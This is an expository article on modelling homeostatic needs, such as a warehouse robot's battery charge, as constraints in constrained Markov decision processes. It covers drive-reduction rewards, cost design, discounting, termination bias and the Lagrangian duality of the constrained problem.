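# Homeostatic needs as constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

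## Homeostasis, reward and constrained decision problems

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps internal variables such as core temperature, blood glucose and water balance within narrow bounds. Each variable has a set point, the value it should stay near. Much of the regulation happens through behaviour. For example, a cold animal moves into the sun and a thirsty one looks for water. Machines also have variables that must stay within bounds, such as battery charge and motor temperature. A robot that fails to regulate either one will eventually stop working, even if it performs its task well.

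Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward, can train agents to regulate such variables. When the agent also has a task, it isn't obvious how one reward should express both goals, because more work is always better but a battery can't be charged past full. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates the two by having the agent maximize its return on the task while keeping some measure of the unmet need below a limit.

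### A robot that works and recharges

A robot carries parcels around a warehouse and has to visit a dock to recharge. Reinforcement learning models its situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its location, whether it holds a parcel, and its battery level) and takes an action $a_t$, such as drive, lift or charge. A transition probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ gives the chance of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A reward function $R(s_t,a_t)$ assigns a number to each step, such as 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise.

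It helps to split the state into external and internal parts, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) recommend in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Here, the external part describes the warehouse and the internal part describes the robot's body. The robot's actions mostly change the external part, and it can raise its battery level only by first going to the dock.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that the robot collects while it follows the policy, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Its expected value is

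$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a parcel delivered a hundred steps from now counts about 37% as much as one delivered now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest $J_R$.

If the robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, a flat battery matters only because it interrupts deliveries. If someone can quickly wheel the robot to the dock so that it can carry on, the best policy may well run the battery flat every day. A designer who wants to prevent this has to include the battery explicitly in the problem. Lithium batteries age faster when they are kept fully charged, so suppose the set point is 60% charge, with a tolerance of 40 percentage points either way. A need consists of a variable, its set point and its tolerance, and this need is unmet whenever the charge drops below 20%.

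### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Most work on reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given, but nobody writes one down for an animal. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that an animal's reward function comes from its body, first in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and then in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Their theory draws on the older psychological idea that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger.

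The theory starts from a space with one dimension for each internal variable. The condition of the body at time $t$ is a point $H_t=(h_{1,t},\dots,h_{N,t})$ in that space, and the set points make up another point, $H^*$. The drive measures how far apart they are:

$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert h_i^*-h_{i,t}\rvert^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

With $m=n=2$, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. (The 2014 article mistakenly gives $m=n=1$ for this case.) Other formulas would also work. Yoshida and colleagues require only that the drive be smallest at the set point and increase steadily away from it.

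Reward is then whatever the drive loses in a step:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

If the robot's drive function uses $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. At 20% charge, the battery is 40 points below its set point of 60%, so the drive is 1,600. Charging to 30% lowers the drive to 900, for a reward of 700. Charging from 50% to 60% gives a reward of only 100, and charging from 60% to 70% gives minus 100 because it overshoots the set point. If the motor temperature is also 40 units from its own set point, charging from 20% to 30% gives about 427 instead of 700, because the second large deviation reduces the effect of correcting the first.

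Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with $n>m>1$ so that, in their model, hungrier rats work harder for food and a strong need suppresses unrelated appetites. The reward is also concave in the size of the outcome, so the simulated animal is risk-averse and prefers a steady supply to a gamble with the same average.

This drive treats excess and shortage alike, which suits body temperature but not every variable. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a one-sided version in which only deviations in one direction count. In that version, an agent that has eaten more than enough has no reason to make itself hungry again.

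The main theorem of the theory is that collecting this reward and staying near the set point are the same objective, provided that the agent discounts the future. The reason is visible in an identity that Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, writes out for an episode of $T$ steps, with $D_t$ short for $D(H_t)$:

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}=D_0-(1-\gamma)\big(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big)-\gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

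The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the only way to increase the total is to make the later drives small. With $\gamma=1$, the middle term vanishes and the total is $D_0-D_T$. A robot that spends all day with a nearly empty battery and recharges to 60% just before the end would then score the same as one that stays there throughout.

Because drives are never negative, the identity also implies that the return from drive reduction can never exceed $D_0$, however long the episode and whatever the policy. This bound is part of why some writers on AI safety favour homeostatic objectives.

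### Adding a task

The reward for parcels has no such ceiling. Every delivery adds 1, so a longer or busier day adds more. Keramati and Gutkin had little reason to consider this, since they studied animals whose primary reward is drive reduction. Their closest case is a model of overeating, in which very palatable food brings a constant bonus on top of its effect on the drive. In their simulation, a deprived agent with ordinary food ended up at its set point. An agent with palatable food of the same nutritional content went past the set point and stayed there, because the bonus never satiated. A bonus for parcels could cause the same kind of lasting deviation.

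A designer can combine a task with a need in at least three ways. The first is to add the two rewards with fixed weights. The second is to change the task reward so that each additional parcel counts for less than the one before. The third is to leave the task reward unchanged and have the agent maximize it, subject to a bound on how far or how often the need goes unmet.

Adding is the obvious thing to try. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of internal regulation in AI, gives a typical form:

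$$r_t=r_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c_H(v_t)$$

Here $c_H$ penalizes internal variables $v_t$ that leave their preferred ranges, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from compensating for internal collapse. With a constant $\lambda$ it generally won't. For example, if an empty battery incurs a penalty of 5 per step and a rush order earns a reward of 6, the sum favours the rush order. A purely homeostatic agent avoids the problem of choosing this weight. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for instance, multiplies drive reduction by a constant, and for an agent with no other reward any positive constant gives the same best policy. When there is also a task reward, the constant determines how much battery charge counts relative to parcels delivered.

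In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) searched by trial and error for penalty weights that would make a simulated video-game character reach a goal while meeting other requirements. They tested seven weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When the only requirement was to look at a marker 90% of the time, many weights worked. When the character also had to stay out of lava, only 2 of 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and did the task well. The third requirement was effectively a homeostatic need, because the character had an energy bar it could recharge and was to spend no more than 1% of its time out of energy. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations worked. The grid was coarse and the training budget was fixed, so good weights may exist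 between the tested points.

Metoyer trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned a drive-reduction reward, with a fixed weight of 1, on top of the task reward, and 71 of 80 training runs learned the task. When Metoyer added an action that reset the agents' internal variables to the set point, only 2 of 80 learned it. The learning algorithm had failed to find policies that earned more reward than giving up. No policy that failed the task could earn more than the starting drive of 0.75, and on all 200 sampled layouts some route to the goal earned more than that. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, every run learned the task. These experiments compare only reward designs, so they leave open whether a bound on the need would have worked better.

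### The constrained problem

The standard treatment of the third approach is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book written with engineering in mind, where a single controller may have to hold down delays and losses while keeping throughput high. A CMDP is a Markov decision process with one or more extra functions $C_1,\dots,C_K$, the costs, and a limit $d_i$ for each. A cost accumulates over time just as reward does:

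$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,K$$

A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. For the robot, $C_1$ could be 1 in each step when the battery is below 20% and 0 otherwise. $J_{C_1}$ is then the expected discounted number of such steps, and $d_1$ is the most the designer will accept. While $J_{C_1}$ is below $d_1$, further charging increases the return only if it helps with deliveries. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a feasible policy can still exceed $d_1$ in some runs.

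A weighted sum of reward and cost cannot always replace the constraint, whatever the weights. Suppose that each morning the robot either skips charging, which yields 10 parcels and one unit of cost, or charges first, which yields 6 parcels and no cost. The limit is an average of 0.25 units a day. The best feasible policy skips charging on a random quarter of mornings and delivers an average of 7 parcels a day. If a penalty $w$ per unit of cost replaces the limit, skipping is worth $10-w$ and charging is worth 6. The robot should then always skip charging if $w$ is below 4 and always charge if $w$ is above 4. At exactly 4, every mixture scores the same, including never charging, so no value of $w$ singles out the best feasible policy.

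*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the mathematics of CMDPs, makes the argument in general. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, and it remains an ordinary Markov decision process when its reward is a weighted sum of rewards. In a CMDP, every deterministic policy may be worse than the best policy. The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts, which it need not in the ordinary case. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that little randomization is needed, since with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. With one need, the agent therefore has to randomize between at most two actions in a single state. The usual training methods do use weights, but the algorithm adjusts them during training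 as Lagrange multipliers.

### Direct and borrowed evidence

Very few studies train agents with homeostatic needs as constraints. The deep-learning and robotics studies that Yoshida and colleagues review mostly concern agents whose reward comes from their internal state and who have no separate task to balance against it. The closest case is the energy requirement used by Roy and colleagues. In their larger test world, where the character cannot move while recharging, an agent trained with four constraints reached its goals and stayed within its energy limit. However, the requirement sets only a minimum energy level, not a set point that the agent must return to when its energy is too high.

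The same authors remarked that constrained reinforcement learning had "almost exclusively been used for safe RL", which trains agents to avoid harm such as collisions. Safe reinforcement learning uses the same definition, which appears in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an influential early algorithm for deep networks, and almost unchanged in *CSPO* (2026). Most of the evidence on how constrained training behaves, including how often agents break their limits, therefore concerns costs that do not represent needs.

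The mathematics of constrained Markov decision processes also applies to homeostatic needs, because the definition does not depend on what a cost measures. Measured violation rates carry over less well. An agent that must avoid obstacles can usually satisfy its constraint by standing still, but a robot that stands still away from its dock runs out of charge. A collision is also over in a moment, while a low battery stays low until the robot reaches the dock. Both differences probably make needs harder to handle, though hardly anyone has tested this directly.

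## Turning a set point into a cost and a limit

The warehouse robot's need is a set point of 60% charge with a tolerance of 40 points. To turn this need into a constraint for training, a designer has to decide what the policy observes, how much cost each deviation incurs, how the costs add up over time and how large the total may be. These choices need care because, under one natural-looking definition, a robot that runs flat early in its shift meets its limit more easily than one that works all day.

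### What the policy observes

The state used as the policy's input has to include the battery level. Otherwise the policy has to treat a robot with 90% charge and a robot with 21% charge in the same aisle alike. The problem also stops being a Markov decision process, because the next battery level depends on the current one, which is not in the state.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin suggest combining every internal condition with every external one. A warehouse robot with 500 possible locations and 101 charge levels then has 50,500 states, and each further variable multiplies that number. They warn that the size of such a state space makes learning "rather impossible in practice", but add that much of it is redundant, since the outside world mostly changes in the same way whether or not the animal is hungry. Neural networks have since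 made size less of an obstacle. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal to forage for two nutrients, using a network that received 69 numbers at each step, only two of which were nutrient levels.

The policy can also observe the deviation from the set point instead of the level. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach because an animal may feel hungry without knowing how much food its body holds. If the set point is fixed, the signed deviation carries the same information as the level. In the original theory, the internal state doesn't change while the agent does nothing, so the agent needs to reach its set point only once. The 2021 paper corrects this by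 making the internal state drift continuously. The robot's transition probabilities likewise must include battery drain, or the constraint becomes almost trivial.

An agent may need to see more than its internal variable to survive. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, simulated an agent that loses 0.05 units of energy per step, gains 0.12 per meal, and dies if its energy gets one unit above or below the set point. Starting from the set point, it starves after 20 steps without food. If it tries to eat at every step and succeeds nine times in ten, it dies of excess after about 18 steps. Only one of three places holds food, and the food occasionally moves. Agents that saw only their current energy did not survive long. Agents that also saw their last action and had a network with a memory did better, because they could work out where the food was.

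### From a deviation to a cost

Let $\delta_t=h_t-h^*$ be the signed gap between the variable and its set point, so that the deviation is $\lvert\delta_t\rvert$, and let $\tau$ be the tolerance. Write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The obvious candidates for a cost are the absolute deviation, the squared deviation, the distance outside the tolerance band, and a flag that is 1 outside the band and 0 inside it:

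$$\lvert\delta_t\rvert,\qquad \delta_t^2,\qquad (\lvert\delta_t\rvert-\tau)_+,\qquad \mathbf{1}[\lvert\delta_t\rvert>\tau]$$

Consider two shifts of 100 steps. In one, the robot is mildly hungry throughout, with its battery 5 points below the set point. In the other, the robot starves for ten steps at 50 points below and spends the remaining ninety at the set point. (A real battery would need time to get from one level to the other.) The mean deviation is 5 points in both shifts, but the costs differ:

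| Cost | 5 points low for 100 steps | 50 points low for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | 500 | 500 |
| Squared deviation | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Distance outside a 40-point band | 0 | 100 |
| Flag for leaving the band | 0 | 10 |

With absolute deviation, no limit can permit the mild shift and rule out the starving one. Squared deviation gives the starving shift ten times the cost of the mild one. It suits variables for which harm grows faster than the deviation, but it still assigns a cost to small deviations that may do no harm.

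The two costs that use the band leave the robot free to work anywhere between 20% and 100% charge, which is the purpose of the tolerance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) measures violation as the distance beyond a threshold. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses a flag, as did the energy requirement in Roy and colleagues' video game. A flag is convenient because its average is the share of time the need goes unmet, but it assigns the same cost to 19% charge and 1% charge. A robot that has already left the band therefore has only an indirect reason to stay near its edge, which is that a nearly flat battery takes longer to charge back into the band.

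The review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes a hybrid used in robots, in which a drive triggers no behaviour below an activation level and counts in full at or above it. As a cost with a 40-point threshold, this rule would assign 41 to a deviation of 41 points, whereas a cost measuring distance outside the band would assign 1.

Choosing the cost that trains most smoothly and setting its limit low enough to protect the band can be very wasteful. Suppose the designer wants the charge outside the band at most 1% of the time and uses squared deviation as the cost. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of time the charge spends more than 40 points from its set point is at most the mean squared deviation divided by 1,600. To guarantee 1%, the designer must therefore limit the mean squared deviation to 16, which typically keeps the charge within about 4 points of its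 set point. The robot would spend much of its day at the dock to meet a requirement that the designer could impose directly by using a flag as the cost.

### Too much and too little

All four formulas treat excess and shortage alike. For a band from $l$ to $u$, a designer can separate them:

$$c^{\text{low}}_t=(l-h_t)_+,\qquad c^{\text{high}}_t=(h_t-u)_+$$

Giving each cost its own limit seems better than adding the two with different weights, which again requires the designer to guess a fixed exchange rate. Low blood glucose can be dangerous within minutes, while moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years, so it makes sense to set a tight limit on the first and a looser one on the second. A single shared limit would let the agent use the whole allowance on whichever deviation is more convenient for its task.

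Behaviour inside the safe range also depends on whether the cost is one-sided or two-sided. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that presses a lever for 1 gram of an outcome in the first hour and only 0.125 grams in the second. Their two-sided agent tries to stay close to the set point, so it waits until it needs a full gram. When the first small dose falls short, it presses in a quick burst to make up the difference and then settles at a new rate. Older feedback models, which only keep the level above the set point, predict a switch from slow to fast pressing with no burst. A designer who cares only about shortage should leave out the cost of excess, because it can affect the timing of ordinary work.

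### Adding up the cost over time

The standard CMDP adds costs with the same discounting as rewards. If the cost is a steady $c$ per step, the discounted sum is

$$c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

A discounted limit $d$ therefore allows a steady cost of $(1-\gamma)d$ per step. If the cost is 1 when the battery is low and 0 otherwise, $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=5$ allow the battery to be low 5% of the time. With $\gamma=0.999$, the same $d$ allows only 0.5%, so raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the robot more far-sighted also tightens the constraint tenfold unless $d$ changes too. This conversion assumes that the process never ends. In an episode of $T$ steps, the discount weights add up to $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 63.4 for 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, so $d=5$ allows the battery to be low about 7.9% of the time.

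These percentages hold only if the cost is spread evenly over time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=1$, the limit would then be 1% of the time. But a robot that keeps its battery in the band for 500 steps and then stays below it forever has a discounted cost of $0.99^{500}/0.01$, or about 0.66, which satisfies the constraint.

A long-run average, the limit of total cost divided by the number of steps, has the opposite weakness. A finite period of neglect has no effect on the average, even if it lasts the robot's entire first week. The average is still the more natural choice for a machine meant to run indefinitely, as long as the machine can recover from such a period.

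An episode total, such as "at most five low steps per shift", is easier to explain to whoever has to approve it. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) says that a limit on the cost of a whole trajectory suits quantities such as total energy consumption. A budget of grid energy can be used at any time of day. A need is less like a budget, because an hour of comfort doesn't undo an hour of overheating. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* points out that good steps cancel bad ones when the violation at each step can be negative as well as positive. For example, a rule that the average charge must be at least 20% would accept a robot that spends half its shift full and the other half flat. Taking the positive part of each violation before adding, as the band costs do, prevents this.

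To limit the probability of ever leaving the band, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first exit only, with no discounting. The expected total cost then equals that probability, but the state needs an extra bit to record whether an exit has happened. Counting every step outside the band is simpler. The expected count is never smaller than the probability of at least one exit, so limiting it to 0.05 per episode guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain an exit. A small exit probability doesn't guarantee a small expected count, because if one episode in a hundred has 500 steps outside the band, the average is already five per episode. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends counting because it gives the learner a finer signal than one yes or no per episode. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018)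 makes the probability of surviving many steps the agent's whole objective, with no separate constraint.

Each of these totals lets the agent accept some deviation now to avoid more later, which can be useful. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues gives the example of a fever, which raises body temperature but helps the body clear an infection and so reduces deviation overall. If the deviation could do permanent damage, a designer would want one of the methods that enforce a bound at every step.

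### How large the limit can be

A limit can be too low for any policy to meet. Suppose the robot starts a shift with 10% charge, 12 steps from the dock, and gains 1 point per step once docked. Even if the drive uses no charge, the robot will have a low battery for 22 steps, at a discounted cost of about 19.8. If every shift begins like this, no policy can meet a limit of 1. Because the limit applies to an average over starting states, it may still be feasible if such shifts are rare. They add about 0.4 to the average cost if they make up one shift in fifty, and nearly 2 if they make up one in ten.

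A sensible check on the limit is to train one policy only to minimize the cost and another only to do the task. The first policy's cost is a rough estimate of the lowest feasible limit. If the limit is above the second policy's cost, the constraint is probably slack and has no effect on the task. Useful limits lie between the two costs.

### Why the limit goes on deviation

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward is the reduction in drive at each step. Without discounting, requiring a minimum total of this reward puts almost no constraint on the need, because the drives between the endpoints cancel and leave only $D_0-D_T$. If both of the 100-step shifts start from the set point and return to it just afterwards, each has a total drive reduction of zero. A shift with the same start and return also has a total of zero even if it is spent entirely at 50 points below the set point.

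With discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. The drive $D_t$ enters with weight $-\gamma^{t-1}$ as the end of one step and with weight $+\gamma^t$ as the start of the next. The sum of these weights is $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, so over an endless run

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

A requirement that the left side be at least $b$ is therefore a bound on discounted deviation in another form:

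$$\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t\le\frac{D_0-b}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound awkwardly depends on the initial drive, $D_0$. If the drive is absolute deviation and $b=-5$, a robot that starts at its set point is allowed a discounted average deviation of up to 5 points, while one that starts 40 points away is allowed up to 45, so the robot in worse condition gets the looser bound. Placing the limit directly on deviation removes this dependence and leaves the designer free to use a band or a flag.

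Discounting also makes the timing of a deviation matter. At $\gamma=0.99$, with absolute deviation as the drive, the mildly hungry shift has a total drive reduction of $-3.17$. The shift with ten starving steps has a total of $-4.78$ if they come first and $-1.93$ if they come last. Keramati and Gutkin use the same effect to predict that an animal offered one outcome that reduces a deviation and another that increases it should take the helpful one first. A robot with this preference would postpone the period when its need goes unmet, and a limit on discounted deviation has the same bias. A designer who wants late neglect to count as much as early neglect needs an undiscounted total or average.

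### When death stops the cost

Simulations of homeostatic agents usually end an episode when an internal variable leaves an allowed range, which also stops the cost from accumulating. In the foraging experiments of Yoshida and colleagues, the simulated animal dies if either nutrient level leaves the range from $-1$ to 1, and otherwise the episode ends after 60,000 steps.

Suppose a shift lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 20 low steps. One robot works the whole shift and has a low battery for 25 steps. Another has 15 low steps before its battery runs out at step 200, which ends the episode. Only the second robot meets the limit. Losing the reward for later deliveries often discourages a robot from letting its battery run out. But ending the episode becomes the better choice if the penalty on a low step exceeds what the robot can earn in that step and it has no quick way to the dock.

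This fault is well known in imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias: if every reward is negative, the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for this in a world with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every true reward is $+1$ in one version and $-1$ in the other. An algorithm that learns negative rewards in both versions will do badly on the first and well on the second, but only because its bias happens to match the second task. A constrained agent could similarly seem to satisfy its limit because its episodes are short. These results come from imitation learning, but the arithmetic is the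 same for any cost that can't be negative.

The repair is to keep charging after death. In the example, the flat robot has 800 steps left, so its total becomes 815 and it fails the limit by a wide margin. In a discounted problem without a fixed end, a cost of $c$ in every later step adds

$$\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

to the cost of the final step, or 99 for a flag at $\gamma=0.99$. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) made the equivalent repair to rewards in imitation learning. Its agents enter an absorbing state, which they never leave and which continues to produce reward, and an extra input tells the network that the episode is over. The paper also tried adding the closed-form sum at the last step and found it much less stable in practice.

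Another approach changes the learner's estimate of the value after an episode terminates. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) observes that setting this value to zero is pessimistic when rewards are always positive and optimistic when they are always negative. It deliberately underestimates this value, however the reward is designed. For a need, the equivalent would be to overestimate the cost that follows death.

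When an episode stops because time has run out, the agent is still alive. Adding the cost of death would penalize good policies, so the learner should instead estimate the ordinary cost that would have followed if the episode had continued.

Even with the repair, death may add less to the cost than the designer intended. At $\gamma=0.99$, a flag that turns on at step 200 and stays on adds about 13.4 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 1 would allow such a death in roughly 7% of episodes. A designer who finds this unacceptable can give death its own undiscounted cost of 1 and set a separate limit on the expected total of that cost, which is the probability of dying.

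Drive reduction already includes a version of this repair. If an episode ends at step $T$ with drive $D_T$, the discounted total includes the term $-\gamma^{T-1}D_T$, which is exactly what the agent would lose by staying at that deviation forever. Keramati and Gutkin's proof doesn't need this term because it covers only paths that end at the set point, where $D_T = 0$.

### Comparisons of homeostatic rewards

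Drive reduction also does well in experiments. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies on simulated bodies with continuous motor control, and the difference in drive performed best. The same group reached the same conclusion in a larger study, *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024). This evidence is encouraging but fairly narrow, since it comes from one group and concerns rewards for staying alive, not constraints on an agent with a separate task.

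A likely reason for the result is reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues notes the connection, and a little algebra makes it visible:

$$D_t-D_{t+1}=\big(D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}\big)-(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$$

The last term is an ordinary penalty on deviation. The bracket is a shaping term whose discounted sum over an endless run is $D_0$ whatever the agent does, so it affects only how soon the agent gets feedback. If the robot raises its charge by one point and keeps it there, drive reduction rewards the whole gain immediately. A penalty on deviation instead becomes slightly smaller in every later step, and the learner has to trace all those small reductions back to one action.

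The same method should work for a cost. The learner could train on a shaped version of the deviation cost, which gives quicker feedback, while the designer checks the unshaped cost against the limit. Shaping shifts the discounted total by an amount that depends on the starting state, so checking the shaped cost against the limit would bring back the problem with $D_0$.

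## The multiplier as the price of a need

Once a designer has chosen a cost and a limit, the agent must learn a policy that keeps the cost within the limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number and have no way to impose a limit. The usual solution is to subtract a price from the reward for each unit of cost, and to search for the price at which the best policy just meets the limit.

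With one need, the Lagrangian of a policy $\pi$ at a price $\lambda\ge 0$ is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The price of a need is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. A policy loses $\lambda$ for every unit by which it exceeds its limit and gains $\lambda$ for every unit it leaves unused.

Imagine a game in which the designer picks a policy and an opponent, who wants the Lagrangian to be as small as possible, then picks $\lambda$. If the policy breaks its limit, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without end and drive the Lagrangian to minus infinity. If the policy meets its limit, the opponent can do no better than remove the $\lambda$ term, which leaves $J_R$. The designer should therefore pick the feasible policy with the highest return, which is the solution to the original problem:

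$$P^*=\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}L(\pi,\lambda)$$

The dual problem lets the opponent move first:

$$D^*=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This order is easier to work with because, once $\lambda$ is fixed, the designer faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $R-\lambda C$, which standard algorithms can solve. Moving second can only help the designer, so $D^*$ is never below $P^*$, and the difference $D^*-P^*$ is called the duality gap.

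### An agent that works or rests

A very small example has an exact solution. At each step an agent either works, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or rests, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. Its mean cost per step may be at most 0.3. The cost could stand for a motor that runs too hot during work and cools as soon as the agent rests. (A real motor would take time to cool.) The agent has only one state, so its policy is a single number $p$, the share of steps it spends working. Its mean reward and mean cost both equal $p$, and

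$$L(p,\lambda)=p-\lambda(p-0.3)=(1-\lambda)\,p+0.3\lambda$$

The best feasible policy is to work 30% of the time. When $\lambda<1$, the reward for working exceeds the penalty, so the agent always works and the Lagrangian is $1-0.7\lambda$. When $\lambda>1$, the agent always rests and the Lagrangian is $0.3\lambda$. The opponent minimizes the Lagrangian by choosing $\lambda^*=1$, which gives a value of 0.3. This equals the constrained optimum, so there is no duality gap.

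The multiplier is a price because it measures how much reward the agent gains per extra unit of allowance. If the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.31, the agent can work one percentage point more of the time and gain 0.01 more reward, so $\lambda^*=1$. If the reward for work were 3 instead of 1, the agent should still work 30% of the time under the original limit, but the multiplier would be 3.

Knowing the right multiplier isn't enough to choose a policy. At $\lambda=1$ the net reward for work is zero, so the agent scores the same whether it works all the time, never or 30% of the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for an agent that moves between a hub and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the hub. Choosing at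 random between the two available moves solves the problem. But if the weights on both regions are below 1, the best policy is to return to the hub at every chance, and if the higher weight is above 1, it is to stay in that region forever. When both weights are exactly 1, every policy ties. The authors expect such ties to be widespread, since ties arise whenever the best policy has to randomize.

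### Why the duality gap closes

The work-or-rest agent has no duality gap, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that its cost is strictly below the limit.

The result is surprising because return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems usually have a duality gap. Suppose a robot must pass two doors to reach its dock, and at each door it either goes through or turns back for good. One policy always goes through, and another always turns back. A policy that averages their action probabilities goes through each door half the time, so it reaches the dock only a quarter of the time, whereas concavity would require at least half.

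Averaging how often the robot visits each door and takes each action there removes the difficulty. If the robot tossed a coin at the start to choose between the two policies, it would reach the second door half the time and always go through. A single policy produces the same frequencies by going through the first door with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1. It reaches the dock half the time, which is the average for the two original policies.

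The general form of this count is the occupation measure, the discounted frequency of each pair of state and action:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Return and cost are linear in the occupation measure $\rho$, since $J_R=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)R(s,a)$ and likewise for $J_C$. Any average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. The CMDP is thus a linear programme in $\rho$, although it isn't convex in $\pi$.

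Paternain and colleagues complete the proof by treating the best return as a function of the limit. Averaging the occupation measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that meets the average limit and earns the average return. The curve of best return against limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. At each limit, a straight line touches the curve from above, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. For the work-or-rest agent, the curve rises with slope 1 until the limit reaches 1 and is flat afterwards.

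*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a problem that lacks this linearity: minimize $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a limit of 0.6, the minimum is 0.8. But minimizing $\cos x + c\sin x$ always gives an endpoint, whatever the value of $c$. The dual problem has an optimal value of 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.4. Choosing $x$ at random, with probability 0.6 of $\pi/2$ and 0.4 of 0, would close the gap, because the average sine would be 0.6 and the average cosine 0.4. A reinforcement learning agent can randomize in this way.

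Constraints that represent needs can easily fail strict feasibility. A designer who wants the battery never to leave its band would set $d=0$, and no policy can get below this limit because costs can't be negative. With finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is still zero, because linear programmes don't need strict feasibility for this. But the multiplier is no longer well defined. If the work-or-rest agent has a limit of 0, every multiplier from 1 upwards is optimal, and a learner that raises the multiplier after each violation never gets a signal to lower it.

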